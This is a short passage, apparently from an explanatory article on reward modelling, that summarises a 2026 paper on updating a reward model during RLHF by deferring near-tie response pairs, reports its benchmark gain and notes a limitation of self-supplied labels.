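The best way to handle near ties can also change during training. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) update a reward model on the policy's own responses while the policy trains. Early on, they leave out responses whose scores are close to the average expected for the prompt, and they include more of them later. The full method raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%. But the reward model supplies its own labels, so if it overlooks an error that makes one strong response worse than another, including that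 pair later won't correct the oversight.
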